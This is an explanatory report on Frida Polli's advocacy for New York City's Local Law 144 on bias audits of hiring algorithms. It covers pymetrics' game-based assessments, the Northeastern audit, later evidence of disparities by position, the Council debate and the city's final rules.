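# Frida Polli's advocacy for New York City's law on auditing hiring algorithms (Local Law 144)

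## Who is Frida Polli, and why would a seller of hiring algorithms want them audited?

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. An employer may use such software to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year for differences in its results by sex, race and ethnicity. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. Frida Polli, a neuroscientist and the chief executive of pymetrics, which sold this kind of software, was one of the people who lobbied for the law.

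Before she worked in hiring, Polli researched the brain, first in a psychiatric neuroimaging group at Massachusetts General Hospital and then as a postdoctoral fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She earned an MBA at Harvard in 2012 and launched pymetrics with a former MIT colleague in 2013. The company assessed job candidates with online games and machine learning. By early 2022 its clients included McDonald's and Kraft Heinz, according to the Wall Street Journal's *AI Could Cut Hiring Biases as Companies Make Push to Find Workers* (2022). Harver, another hiring-software company, bought pymetrics that August and made Polli its chief data science officer. In 2023 she founded Alethia AI, which works on the ethical use of AI, and in 2024 she became a visiting innovation scholar at MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing.

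Polli's case for algorithms starts from how badly people hire. In a Harvard Business Review article, *Using AI to Eliminate Bias from Hiring*, she argued that recruiters reading résumés show unconscious bias against women, minorities and older workers. She added that they look at only 10% to 20% of the roughly 250 applicants for an average opening. They pick the ones who seem most promising, which tends to mean Ivy League students, competitors' staff and friends of current employees. On her account, an algorithm that discriminates has learned to do so from human decisions, so its failings are mainly evidence of human bias.

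"Unlike their biased human counterparts, at least the AI can be corrected," pymetrics (2023) wrote in a white paper, which likened an audit to the safety tests a new car goes through before anyone drives it. The ability to correct an algorithm explains much of why Polli wanted audits. If the selling point of a hiring algorithm is that its maker can find and remove the bias, a customer needs a way to check that the maker has done it.

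Her premise about human hiring has support outside the industry. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, from Brookings, notes that older tools such as cognitive ability tests can also have dramatic racial biases, and accepts that algorithms can reduce bias if employers implement them carefully. Whether algorithms fix the problem in practice is less certain. Shervin Khodabandeh of Boston Consulting Group told Quartz that "there is no such thing as unbiased data", and software that learns from a company's top performers tends to pick people who resemble the existing workforce. Polli made a similar complaint about traditional tests, but pymetrics also trained its models on top performers, so avoiding bias depended heavily on how it adjusted those models afterwards.

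### How a pymetrics assessment worked

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, gives the fullest public account of pymetrics' process. A job analyst from pymetrics first asked the employer what the job involved and how it judged good performance. The employer then had its high performers in that job, typically 50 to 100 people, play twelve games that pymetrics had adapted from published psychology experiments. The games can't be won or lost. The software records how a person plays and converts this into several dozen measurements, which are meant to capture traits such as attention and tolerance for risk.

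Data scientists at pymetrics next trained a model to distinguish the high performers' play from that of a comparison sample from the company's database of more than two million players. The model was a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the boundary that best separates two sets of examples. Before releasing it, they tested it for disparate impact on a separate set of past players, usually more than 10,000, who had volunteered their sex and race.

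Disparate impact is a term from US discrimination law. It means that a practice which looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended that. The usual first check is simple arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates whom the tool moves forward, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If a tool passes 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible disparate impact. It does not settle the matter: a low ratio can arise by chance in a small pool, and an employer may lawfully keep a test with a low ratio if the test is job-related. (Polli's article calls this exception a loophole, because where past bias has made all the "successful"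 employees white men, a job-related test will favor white men.)

If a model failed the check, the data scientists searched through combinations of the game measurements for the one that predicted best with the smallest gap between groups. They did not adjust anyone's score according to race or sex, since the model never had that information. When no combination passed, they went back to the employer to rethink who counted as a high performer, or released no model. So a "debiased" model here is one within the federal tolerance, such as a model with an impact ratio of 0.81.

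Applicants then played the same games, and the model typically labelled the top 30% of scores "highly recommended", the next 20% "recommended" and the rest "not recommended". The company said it kept testing each model against the people who actually applied. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a study of automated hiring from a UK perspective, notes that the company also released its bias-testing software, audit-AI, as open source.

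### The Northeastern audit

In March 2020 pymetrics and Northeastern University signed a contract for an outside audit. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern, and three colleagues spent that summer on the narrow question of whether the company's code prevented the release of any model that broke the four-fifths rule.

The auditors found that it mostly did. The code calculated impact ratios correctly for seven groups (two sexes and five racial and ethnic categories), and no demographic data went into training. The auditors then acted as a dishonest client might, feeding the system rigged data about "successful employees", but never got a biased model past the checks. The human side was less secure, because the software didn't stop a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading a model anyway. To guard against this, pymetrics had a checklist of more than 100 questions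 and a review by a second data scientist, which Wilson and colleagues considered reasonable.

The auditors looked hardest at missing data. Where a player had skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median player's value. Some groups had more gaps than others, and groups often played differently, so filling gaps this way could in principle have distorted the test. When they repeated the calculation with other ways of filling the gaps, the model still passed.

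The auditors concluded that pymetrics passed, with important qualifications. They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine models that pymetrics had customized for particular clients, or the company's yearly checks on models already in use. Most of their work concerned a single client's model, the only one that came with its full data. They also did not ask whether the games identify good workers, a limit that Wilson stressed again to the trade publication HR Brew.

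*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) uses the audit as its main example of research with a conflict of interest. Pymetrics had paid for the audit and shaped its scope. Four of the 2021 paper's eight authors worked for the company, and Polli was listed last, where computer scientists often put the senior author. Young and colleagues compare this with medicine, where company-funded drug trials can use rigorous methods and still, taken together, favor the sponsor.

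The auditors had anticipated a good deal of this. They conceded that taking payment raises legitimate doubts about objectivity, but argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them. Their safeguards were fairly elaborate:

- The money went to the university as a grant, and all of it arrived before the team delivered its findings.
- The team did not tell pymetrics which tests it planned to run.
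- It kept the right to publish bad results, after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem.
- It posted the contract and the budget on its *Algorithm Audits* web page.

According to a footnote in the paper, the co-authors from pymetrics contributed to its background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

This reply holds up well on authorship but is weaker on scope. The Northeastern team also wrote a report without pymetrics co-authors, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, and reached the same verdict in almost the same words. On scope, the auditors argue that federal regulators had proposed the four-fifths rule, and that a company that gave up accuracy to meet another standard of fairness might invite lawsuits. That is a sensible reason for pymetrics to use the rule, but less obviously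 a reason for auditors to promise not to question it. Opinion on the audit remains divided. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents it as an example of accountability done well.

Polli told the Wall Street Journal that experts from Northeastern had audited her company's algorithms to ensure that they did not inadvertently discriminate. Her claim went further than the auditors' finding, which was that a particular test, run on past players before release, worked as the company described.

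### What happened with real applicants

Six years after the audit, outside researchers checked what the models had done in use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all the applications, the selection rate was 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which looks fine. Researchers at pymetrics, including Polli, had published a similar pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

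Pooling results across positions can hide disparities, though. If a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women might still match. US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues did too, and counted a position as failing only if the ratio fell below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Among the positions with enough data to test, 10.6% failed for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. The failing positions drew about 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have gone forward.

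These figures do not show that any employer broke the law, or which applicants would have done the job well. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the problem. The results are also consistent with the audit. Wilson and colleagues had warned that the past players in the company's test set might not resemble the people who apply for a given job. They were partly reassured by the company's promise to retest models in use and retire the ones that failed, but they did not check that retesting. The 2026 results suggest that it missed a fair number of failing models or caught them late, although the company's own testing guide, as quoted in the auditors' report, called for repeating the calculation for every position and location.

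The study's existence does count in Polli's favor. The company shared its data under an agreement that did not let it edit or veto the research, and the researchers thank Polli by name for help with access. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that Harver did not respond to a request for comment.

### The bill as introduced

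Laurie Cumbo, the City Council's majority leader, sponsored the bill that Polli would support, Int. 1894. It came before the Council on February 27, 2020, the month before pymetrics signed its contract with Northeastern. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020) described it as an early local response to "hiring robots." Illinois already had a narrower law on AI analysis of video interviews.

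In its original form the bill was chiefly a rule for sellers. It covered "automated employment decision tools", meaning systems that use algorithms to filter candidates or to decide other terms of employment. The official summary, which the NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Public Engagement Showreel* (2020) quotes, sets three conditions for selling one: a bias audit within the year before the sale, a yearly audit service at no extra cost to the buyer, and a notice that the tool was subject to the law. Employers had a lighter duty. Within 30 days of using a tool on a candidate, they had to tell that person so and name the qualifications or characteristics it had screened for. Violations carried a penalty. (The Council later rewrote much of this.)

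Little of it would have been new to pymetrics. The company already tested its models for bias before release and, according to the auditors' report, had "vocally adopted" ethics and fairness to set itself apart from competitors. It had also undergone an outside audit a few months before the Council's hearing on November 13, 2020. A rival that had never calculated an impact ratio would have had much more to do, which is why critics could later accuse Polli of self-interest. The required audit also covered only bias, not whether a tool works. Experts whom the NYU center recruited for the hearing wanted auditors to examine effectiveness as well, which the Northeastern team had not tested in its audit of pymetrics.

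## What did Polli tell the City Council and the public, and what did her opponents answer?

The City Council's Committee on Technology held a virtual hearing on Int. 1894 on November 13, 2020. Ars Technica's *New York City proposes regulating algorithms used in hiring* (2021) reports that Polli supported the bill there, but does not quote her testimony. It reports that the founder of HiredScore, a New York company whose software picks out promising applicants from résumés and other data, also supported the bill at the hearing. CBS News' *New York City wants to restrict artificial intelligence in hiring* quotes HiredScore's chief executive, Athena Karp, from the hearing but includes nothing from Polli. The best record of her case for the bill is therefore a handful of interviews. Her longest statement appeared three weeks after the hearing in an article by SHRM, an association for human resources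 professionals. The article doesn't say where she made the statement.

City officials were not ready for the bill. John Paul Farmer, the city's technology chief, testified that audits had "no standard definition" and that he had not yet taken part in any talks about regulating AI in hiring. The bill would have let the Commission on Human Rights, the city's anti-discrimination agency, write the detailed rules, but its deputy commissioner, Brittny Saunders, was concerned about the agency's resources. (Fuchs's law journal note, *Hired by a Machine*, cites the hearing transcript for this testimony.) Robert Holden, the committee's chair, also doubted that a city short of cash could work out how to scrutinize hiring software. He told Ars Technica that representatives of companies the bill would cover had been contacting him, and some had assured him the industry could regulate itself, whereas Polli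 was asking for a law.

### What buyers and candidates would learn

Polli's simplest argument was that people should know how biased a hiring tool is. Speaking as someone who built and sold such tools, she told SHRM she saw no reason to leave out "clear information about the bias and hiring tool". In November 2021, just after the bill passed, she told the Associated Press that the technology was very positive but could do a lot of harm without more transparency. The next month she told SHRM that employers had nowhere to look up the disparate impact of competing products. "There is no public scoring of these products in any way," she said.

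Few people in the debate disputed that buyers needed this. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, backed the bill for the same reason, saying an audit would help employers check what vendors told them. But the bill that Polli supported in 2020 did not provide for public scoring. According to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), a law firm's summary, the seller had to give the audit results to the purchaser. The bill's critics asked for publication. In a letter that BetaNYC (2020) signed and posted, civil rights groups proposed that companies report every audit to the Commission on Human Rights, which would publish as much as it could and keep a "banned list" of tools found to be biased. The Council later added a duty to publish a summary of the results, so Polli's best argument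 for the finished law rests on a provision much closer to her opponents' request than to the original bill.

Candidates were to get less information than buyers. Sarah Myers West (2020) of the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told the committee that the vendors' customers are employers, not workers. She said several prominent vendors offered to cover their customers' legal costs. An employer mostly wants to know whether a tool is legally safe and picks good people, while a rejected applicant wants to know what counted against her and whether the tool was wrong.

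Stoyanovich (2020), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, proposed helping applicants too, with a short, standard notice, like a nutrition label on food, that explained what the tool had measured and why it mattered for the job. An applicant could use it to correct a mistake, or perhaps to take a certification exam before applying again. She thought even the bill's plainer notice was worth having. At public meetings she had organized with the Queens Public Library, many people were surprised to learn how widely employers used these tools. "I hope that the bill will go forward," she told Ars Technica. "I also hope it will be revised."

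### Whether an audit holds algorithms to a higher standard

Polli also told SHRM that to improve diversity, companies should change their hiring systems instead of trying to change people's minds. She argued that algorithms could be "intentionally designed to mitigate bias in a way that human minds cannot", and that the bill's audits would hold them to that standard.

The Consumer Data Industry Association (2020), which represents credit bureaus and background-check companies, agreed with nearly all of this but opposed the bill. In a letter to Holden the day before the hearing, it argued that software reduces unconscious bias, for example by applying the same rules to every applicant's criminal record. It objected that the bill would put new burdens on the software and none on managers who go by instinct, at a time when the pandemic had made jobs scarce and hiring slow. Employers and background-check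 firms already had to follow federal credit-reporting law and the city's strict limits on asking about criminal records.

The association was right that the bill treated people and software differently. Human recruiters and hiring tools both had to comply with the city's existing discrimination law, but the bill added a yearly audit for the tools, which was supposed to predict whether they would comply. According to Crowell & Moring, most private employers had no legal duty to collect applicants' demographic data, so many could not have calculated an impact ratio for their own recruiters.

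There are decent reasons to treat software differently from recruiters, though. A company can run a model on 10,000 past candidates and count the results, which it can't do with a recruiter. A vendor's methods also affect far more candidates than one manager's habits, since many employers use the same product. And if the association was right that software reduces bias, an audit would be a good way to prove it. Stoyanovich told the committee that vendors often say algorithms are the only option because people are biased, and warned that it was dangerous to take this on faith. She added that an audit is only as good as the standard behind it.

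Most vendors had in mind the four-fifths rule, a standard that compares selection rates between groups. Manish Raghavan, then a researcher at Cornell who studied hiring algorithms, called the bill a step in the right direction but argued that comparing selection rates was not enough (*Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, 2020). He was worried about differential validity, which means that a tool judges one group more accurately than another.

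A hiring tool can pass the four-fifths rule and still miss most of the best Black applicants. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply, and 20 in each group would be excellent at the job. The tool recommends 30 people from each group, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. It finds 18 of the 20 best white applicants, but among the Black applicants it does no better than chance and finds about 6 of the 20 best. The other 14 or so lose out to weaker Black applicants.

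Raghavan noted that the law as courts then read it did not explicitly forbid this. He still wanted the bill to require auditors to report it, hoping that vendors would then fix it. Polli does not seem to have answered him in public. She could have objected that the test needs records of how well people from each group later do the job, and that many employers may not have enough of these records. But without the test, "higher standards" meant only that the tool recommends different groups at similar rates. Neither pymetrics' routine check nor the Northeastern audit tested for more than that.

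### A moderate law or a tougher one

By early 2021 Polli was defending the bill against people who thought it was too weak. She acknowledged to Ars Technica that the audit requirement could be tougher, but she saw no clear, workable way to strengthen it and preferred an imperfect law to none. She called the bill "moderate, but in a powerful way".

The critics she had to persuade included a dozen civil rights and labor groups, among them the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute. On the day of the hearing, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, issued a press release titled *12 Civil Rights Groups Warn NYC Legislation May ‘Rubberstamp’ Biased A.I* (2020). Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the group, told the committee that the bill as worded would be a rubber stamp for some of the worst algorithmic discrimination.

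The groups' letter to Cumbo, the bill's sponsor, explains why. The bill asked for an "impartial evaluation" but did not say that an outsider had to carry it out, so a vendor could check its own product and call that an audit. Nor did the bill penalize anyone for selling or using a tool that the audit found to be biased. The groups said they could not support it without changes, and their requests included:

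- an independent auditor, and a chance for workers to audit a hiring process themselves;
- liability for selling or using a biased tool;
- a right for applicants to sue, with their lawyers' fees paid if they win;
- a wider definition that takes in applicant tracking systems and digital personality tests;
- the same rules for the city's own hiring.

Polli's reply about practicality answers only some of this. Farmer's testimony suggests that there was no agreed method for auditing a hiring algorithm at the time, and the groups themselves said that the city would have to work with many parties to define one. But neither a right to sue nor a penalty for selling a tool that has failed its audit requires new statistics. Experts whose testimony the NYU Center for Responsible AI summarized also wanted the audit to determine whether employers could legally use a tool in the city. One can oppose these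 measures for other reasons, such as the cost of lawsuits, but Polli doesn't discuss them in her quoted remarks.

The letter also made a more technical objection. Discrimination law concerns the people who apply for a particular job, so an audit done before a sale with the vendor's data can't show that a tool complies. The employer has to supply data too. The bill did require sellers to offer yearly audits after the sale, but it did not say whose data those audits should use. Later evidence about pymetrics' own models supported the objection. The models had to pass a test on past players, yet Bommasani and colleagues found that some failed the four-fifths rule with real applicants.

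By April 2021 some critics no longer wanted an audit. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, which 13 groups signed, asked the Council to replace it with a moratorium on all automated employment decision tools until the city had a workable way to regulate them. The signatories pointed out that a rule on selling these tools would miss companies such as Amazon that build their own, and that vendors could treat the low fines as a cost of doing business. They also wrote that there was "no consensus on what an effective bias audit would look like".

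Polli more or less shared this premise, but she concluded that the city should start with a modest audit, while the 13 groups concluded that employers should stop using the tools in the meantime. She seems not to have replied publicly to the letter calling for a moratorium, which would have shut down pymetrics' hiring business in the city. Her earlier arguments suggest she might have said that if employers went back to reading résumés, applicants would face human bias, which she thought was worse. This is a serious point, but it depends on the tools being fairer than the recruiters they replace, and the bill's audits would not have compared the two.

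Much of the disagreement was about what would follow a weak law. Mark MacCarthy, a senior fellow at Brookings, shared Polli's optimism. In HR Brew's *NYC passes new legislation targeting bias in automated hiring software* (2021), he argued that the industry should get into the habit of auditing early, before bad practices became the norm. But Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, feared that people might come to see the bill "as the standard almost by default", as he told Axios in *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* (2021). Polli said in the same article that the law "could be a big moment for the responsible regulation of this field". In a way, she and Scherer both predicted that other places would copy New York, but he thought New York had set a poor example.

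### Disability and age

Disability groups supported the bill's aims but asked for changes in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), a letter signed by 20 organizations in February 2021. According to the letter, about 34% of disabled people had jobs, compared with 79% of people without disabilities, and hiring software could widen this gap. Many tools look for traits that a model group of employees share. A disabled applicant may lack those traits but still be able to do the job with a reasonable accommodation, such as different equipment or extra time. The letter did not name pymetrics, but the company built its models similarly, from the game play of an employer's high performers.

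The original bill covered every group that the city's discrimination law protects, including disabled and older people. The final version required tests only by sex, race and ethnicity. When SHRM asked Polli about criticism of this change in December 2021, she answered that vendors don't get information on age and disability from candidates, and that "it is illegal to ask a candidate about a disability". She agreed that there should be better safeguards. She said pymetrics worked around the problem by comparing people who had chosen accommodations with people who had not.

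Others had made similar points about the statistics. Raghavan had told the Council that an auditor can't measure bias against a group if the vendor doesn't know who belongs to it, and that collecting such data might be undesirable. The Consumer Data Industry Association had complained that the original bill would push companies to ask applicants about their sexual orientation and reproductive health decisions. The workaround is sensible, but it misses disabled people who never ask for an accommodation, perhaps because they don't know what the games measure.

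The disability groups had anticipated her objection. They wrote that a statistical audit can't capture the vast range of disabilities, and most of their requests required no count of disabled applicants. Vendors would have to explain how they designed their tools to avoid the bias that audits miss. Employers would have to tell applicants what a tool measured before they took the test, offer another test without penalty, and explain rejections afterwards. Notice after the test, which the original bill allowed, would come too late for anyone to ask for an accommodation. Polli did praise the final law's rules on notifying candidates, but her point about missing data is a weak reason to leave disability out of a law on hiring algorithms. It is weaker still for age, because past players had volunteered their sex and race to pymetrics and she didn't explain why they could not have volunteered their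 age.

### The charge of self-interest

O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, an Associated Press article, reported that pymetrics had also lobbied for the bill and that the bill favored firms "that already publish fairness audits", pymetrics among them. ProPublica's *Lobbying by pymetrics*, a page of federal disclosures, lists the company's lobbying contacts with Congress, the White House and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The stated subject, legislation on "fair and ethical artificial intelligence (AI) in hiring", doesn't show what pymetrics asked for.

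Polli spoke openly about the law's effect on the market. She told HR Brew that any vendor that wanted clients in New York City would need an audit, even one based abroad, and she called the prospect of public reporting "super exciting". Pymetrics had a head start on such audits, and the law would give employers who had never asked vendors about bias a legal reason to ask.

The law seemed unlikely to hurt competitors much. HireVue, a video-interview company that, according to Fuchs, more than a third of the Fortune 100 used, also welcomed the bill and said it demanded the high standards HireVue had always supported. The Associated Press found little vocal opposition among the vendors that employers most often used. Stoyanovich told the news agency that the audit requirements were rudimentary and "very easy to meet". If she was right, the law was not much of a barrier to anyone. Vendors more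 likely benefited by getting official approval easily, which also made harsher measures such as a moratorium less likely. That fits the civil rights groups' worry about a rubber stamp better than it fits the idea that pymetrics wanted to shut out competitors.

Polli's stake in the bill does not make her arguments wrong. Stoyanovich and MacCarthy also supported it, and neither was selling hiring software. The case for telling buyers and candidates about bias does not depend on who makes it. Her stake matters more where the public had to rely on her judgment as an insider, especially for her claim that nobody knew a practical way to make the audit tougher. Farmer's testimony partly supports that claim. But requiring an independent auditor was an obvious improvement, and pymetrics had good reason to know it was practical because it had hired one that spring.

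## What did the Council pass, and what do the city's rules require?

The bill that the New York City Council passed in November 2021 kept the yearly bias audit but changed most of the other provisions. The original bill would have made it illegal to sell an unaudited tool. The amended text, *Int. No. 1894-A*, instead makes it illegal for an employer or employment agency to use one, and it gives vendors no duties.

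| | Original bill, 2020 | Amended bill, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Mainly sellers | Employers and employment agencies |
| Decisions covered | Hiring and other terms of employment | Hiring and promotion |
| Auditor | Anyone "impartial" | An independent auditor |
| Groups the audit must test | All those that city discrimination law protects | Sex, race and ethnicity |
| Who sees the results | The buyer | The public, in a summary on the employer's website |
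| Notice to candidates | Within 30 days of use | At least ten business days before use |

Several of these changes gave critics what they had asked for. Earlier notice leaves a disabled applicant time to request an accommodation. Because the duty falls on employers, the law also covers companies that build their own software. The text makes no exception for in-house tools, although O'Brien reported that the audits would probably not affect those at companies like Amazon. The shift to employers meant that the law no longer regulated pymetrics directly, but its clients would need the audits and would presumably turn to pymetrics for them.

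An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so 30 days could lead to fines of up to $44,000. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. The law does not expressly give applicants a new right to sue, but it preserves any right they already had.

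### The vote and the call for a veto

The Council passed the bill by 38 votes to 4 on November 10, 2021. Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told O'Brien that the city had chosen "a very weak and vague standard" for audits. In its newsletter *Flawed NYC AI Hiring Bill is a Cautionary Tale* (2021), the center complained that the Council had weakened the bill at the last minute behind closed doors. The final text is stamped 11:32 p.m. on November 1, nine days before the vote, which is consistent with a last-minute change.

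The charge is about half right on substance. Dropping age, disability and sexual orientation from the audit seriously weakened the bill, but the independent auditor, published summary and earlier notice strengthened it. The newsletter also objected that late changes had removed provisions on rulemaking and enforcement. Losing the rulemaking provisions mattered less than it might have, because the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection later wrote rules under its general powers.

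In the Gotham Gazette's *Mayor Must Veto Bill Passed by City Council*, Albert Fox Cahn and his colleague Evan Enzer urged Mayor Bill de Blasio to stop the bill, arguing that vendors would use its weak rules to assure employers that automated hiring was safe. They were right that a tool with a bad audit result would face no consequences under the law, but wrong that the Commission on Human Rights would enforce it. The text lets the city's lawyers go to court on the department's behalf. De Blasio's office had said that he supported the bill, but he neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became law.

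### No pass mark

Under the law, an employer may use a hiring tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. This is a weaker requirement than the one in O'Brien's article, which said the bill would ban hiring tools unless a yearly audit could show that they would not discriminate.

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and the tool moves 200 of the men and 120 of the women forward. The selection rates are 20% for men and 15% for women. The women's impact ratio is 15/20, or 0.75, below the four-fifths mark. The employer must publish that figure but may keep using the tool.

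The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection later wrote rules that didn't add a pass mark either. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes two made-up audits as models. One has a group with a ratio of 0.789 and the other has a group at 0.33, but the notice includes no instruction for the employer to act on either result.

An employer with a ratio of 0.75 could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law, and it would have published the evidence on its website. Local Law 144 therefore relies on outsiders, whether applicants, lawyers or employers comparing products, to read the numbers and act on them. This is close to Polli's argument for transparency. Having to publish the results also gives an employer with bad numbers a good reason to argue that its software isn't covered.

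### Which tools count

The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2023, but the department didn't publish its first draft of the rules until September 2022. Schmidt and Hendrick (2022) reported in *Clarification Issued on NYC Law 144 Automated Employment Decision Tool* that the department put off enforcement until April 15 because so many people had commented. A revised draft followed on December 23, with a hearing a month later. The department issued the final rules on April 6, 2023, and moved the start of enforcement to July 5, according to the National Law Review's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* (2023).

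Much of the argument was over a single phrase. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the rules, a tool does this only if the employer uses its output in one of three ways:

- as the only factor in the decision;
- as one of several factors, with more weight than any other;
- to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

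The first draft had said "overrule or modify". The December draft cut "or modify", which took out tools that merely shift a recruiter's opinion.

Critics thought this left out most hiring software. The department's collection of letters on the December draft, *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), includes one in which the New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that an employer could use two tools, weight them equally and audit neither. Data & Society, a research institute, asked how the department would get employers to account reliably for the weights they used. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the Council's technology committee by then, feared that the city was "gutting much of the original intent of this law". The technology trade group TechNet instead wanted the rules to cover a tool only if it counted for "substantially more" than any other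 factor.

Polli sided with the critics. She was ill on the day of the hearing, January 23, 2023, so Sara Kassir of pymetrics read her statement, which appears in the department's transcript, *DCWP Rules Hearing* (2023). In the statement, Polli also summarized her 2020 testimony to the Council. She had told the committee that many New York employers sincerely wanted a more diverse workforce but had too little public information to tell which products were built with equity in mind.

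Polli said she had been grateful that the law seemed to cover both old and new hiring technology. She warned that the draft rules would exempt "many, if not most, hiring technologies", and that the city might then see no benefit from the law.

The draft seemed to be based on the assumption that a tool was less risky if a person had the final say. Polli's best argument against this was that human reviewers rely on implicit biases and stereotypes, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce disparate impact. This follows from what she had always said about recruiters, and it is a good reason to audit a tool even when a recruiter makes the final decision.

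Polli overstated how narrow the draft was. She said a tool had to override human decision makers to be covered, but that was one of three alternatives. Two other speakers, Council Member Selvena Brooks-Powers and Andrew Hamilton, a former president of the National Black MBA Association's New York chapter, made much the same mistake. Even read correctly, the test was narrow. Shea Brown, whose company BABL AI sells audits and so stood to gain from a broader law, said that most automated systems are meant to assist recruiters, and that vendors could claim an exemption because their systems' output was one factor among many.

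Polli had a commercial interest here too. The draft also defined machine learning and similar techniques, and covered a tool only if a computer had helped choose the inputs and their weights, and the developer had refined the model by cross-validation (repeatedly testing it on data held back from training) or by using separate training and testing data. Pymetrics' models probably met this definition, but a traditional test with a human-written scoring key would not. The draft could therefore have required pymetrics' clients to publish their impact ratios, but not employers using traditional tests. Polli told the department that she wanted the technologies on "an even playing field".

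That would have benefited her company, but also applicants. Hamilton, who did not speak for a vendor, made the same point about computer-scored tests, which employers had used for years to accept or reject applicants. A biased test does the same harm whether a person or a computer set its weights.

Polli got a small part of what she wanted. The final rules dropped the condition about cross-validation and testing data, after Nathan Mondragon of HireVue warned that vendors could escape the law by skipping cross-validation. But a computer must still have helped set the inputs and weights, and the three-part test did not change. Kassir said a written version of Polli's statement would follow. It is not among the 19 online comments on the department's page for the revised rules, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, none of which is in the name of Polli, pymetrics or Harver.

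### Who may audit

The law requires an independent auditor but doesn't define one. The first draft of the rules accepted anyone "not involved in using or developing" the tool. In a comment on the department's page for that draft, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), Mike Fetzer noted that this seemed to let a vendor audit its own product, as long as different employees did the work.

Under the final rules, an auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it also can't work for the vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either.

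Industry groups had asked the department to go back to the looser definition. The payroll company ADP said that in-house experts often understood the systems best. The job site Indeed estimated that the United States had about 200 qualified bias auditors and predicted a backlog. BSA, a software trade group, objected that there were no agreed standards for AI audits and no professional body for AI auditors. The final rules don't solve that problem, since they set no qualifications for auditors. But a shortage of standards is at least as good a reason to distrust a company's audit of itself as to distrust an outside audit.

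The definition does not cover audit fees, so an auditor paid by the vendor can presumably qualify. Pymetrics paid Northeastern for its audit, but that audit would not have met the rules because the team had agreed not to test combined groups such as Black women.

### Combined groups and pooled data

The rules require impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. Separate ratios for sex and race can hide a much lower ratio for a combined group. In one of the department's hypothetical audits, the ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but 0.33 for Asian women.

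BSA objected that federal regulators don't require these combinations. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, whose members study hiring tests, warned that ratios for very small groups would be unstable. In the department's other sample audit, for example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. The final rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must explain the omission and give the group's size and selection rate.

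An audit must normally use data from the tool's actual use, which the rules call historical data. An auditor may use other data, such as results from a trial, only if there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. This requirement partly addresses the civil rights groups' objection in 2020 to audits based only on a vendor's data.

The rules also let employers share an audit that pools their results. An employer may rely on a shared audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. ADP welcomed this because separate audits would burden small businesses. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted each audit to show the employer's own results separately, but the department did not require that.

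Pooling results can hide failures for individual positions. Bommasani and colleagues found that pymetrics' models passed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants overall but failed it for some positions. If an auditor treated the company's models as one tool, a client could publish the reassuring overall figure and nothing about the job it was filling. The psychologists' society had complained that the draft did not explain when two employers' versions of a tool were similar enough to combine, and the final rules don't either.

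Another weakness is that auditors leave out everyone whose sex or race is unknown, although they report how many there were. Most applicants in pymetrics' records had not stated their race, so a published ratio could describe only a minority of the people a tool assessed.

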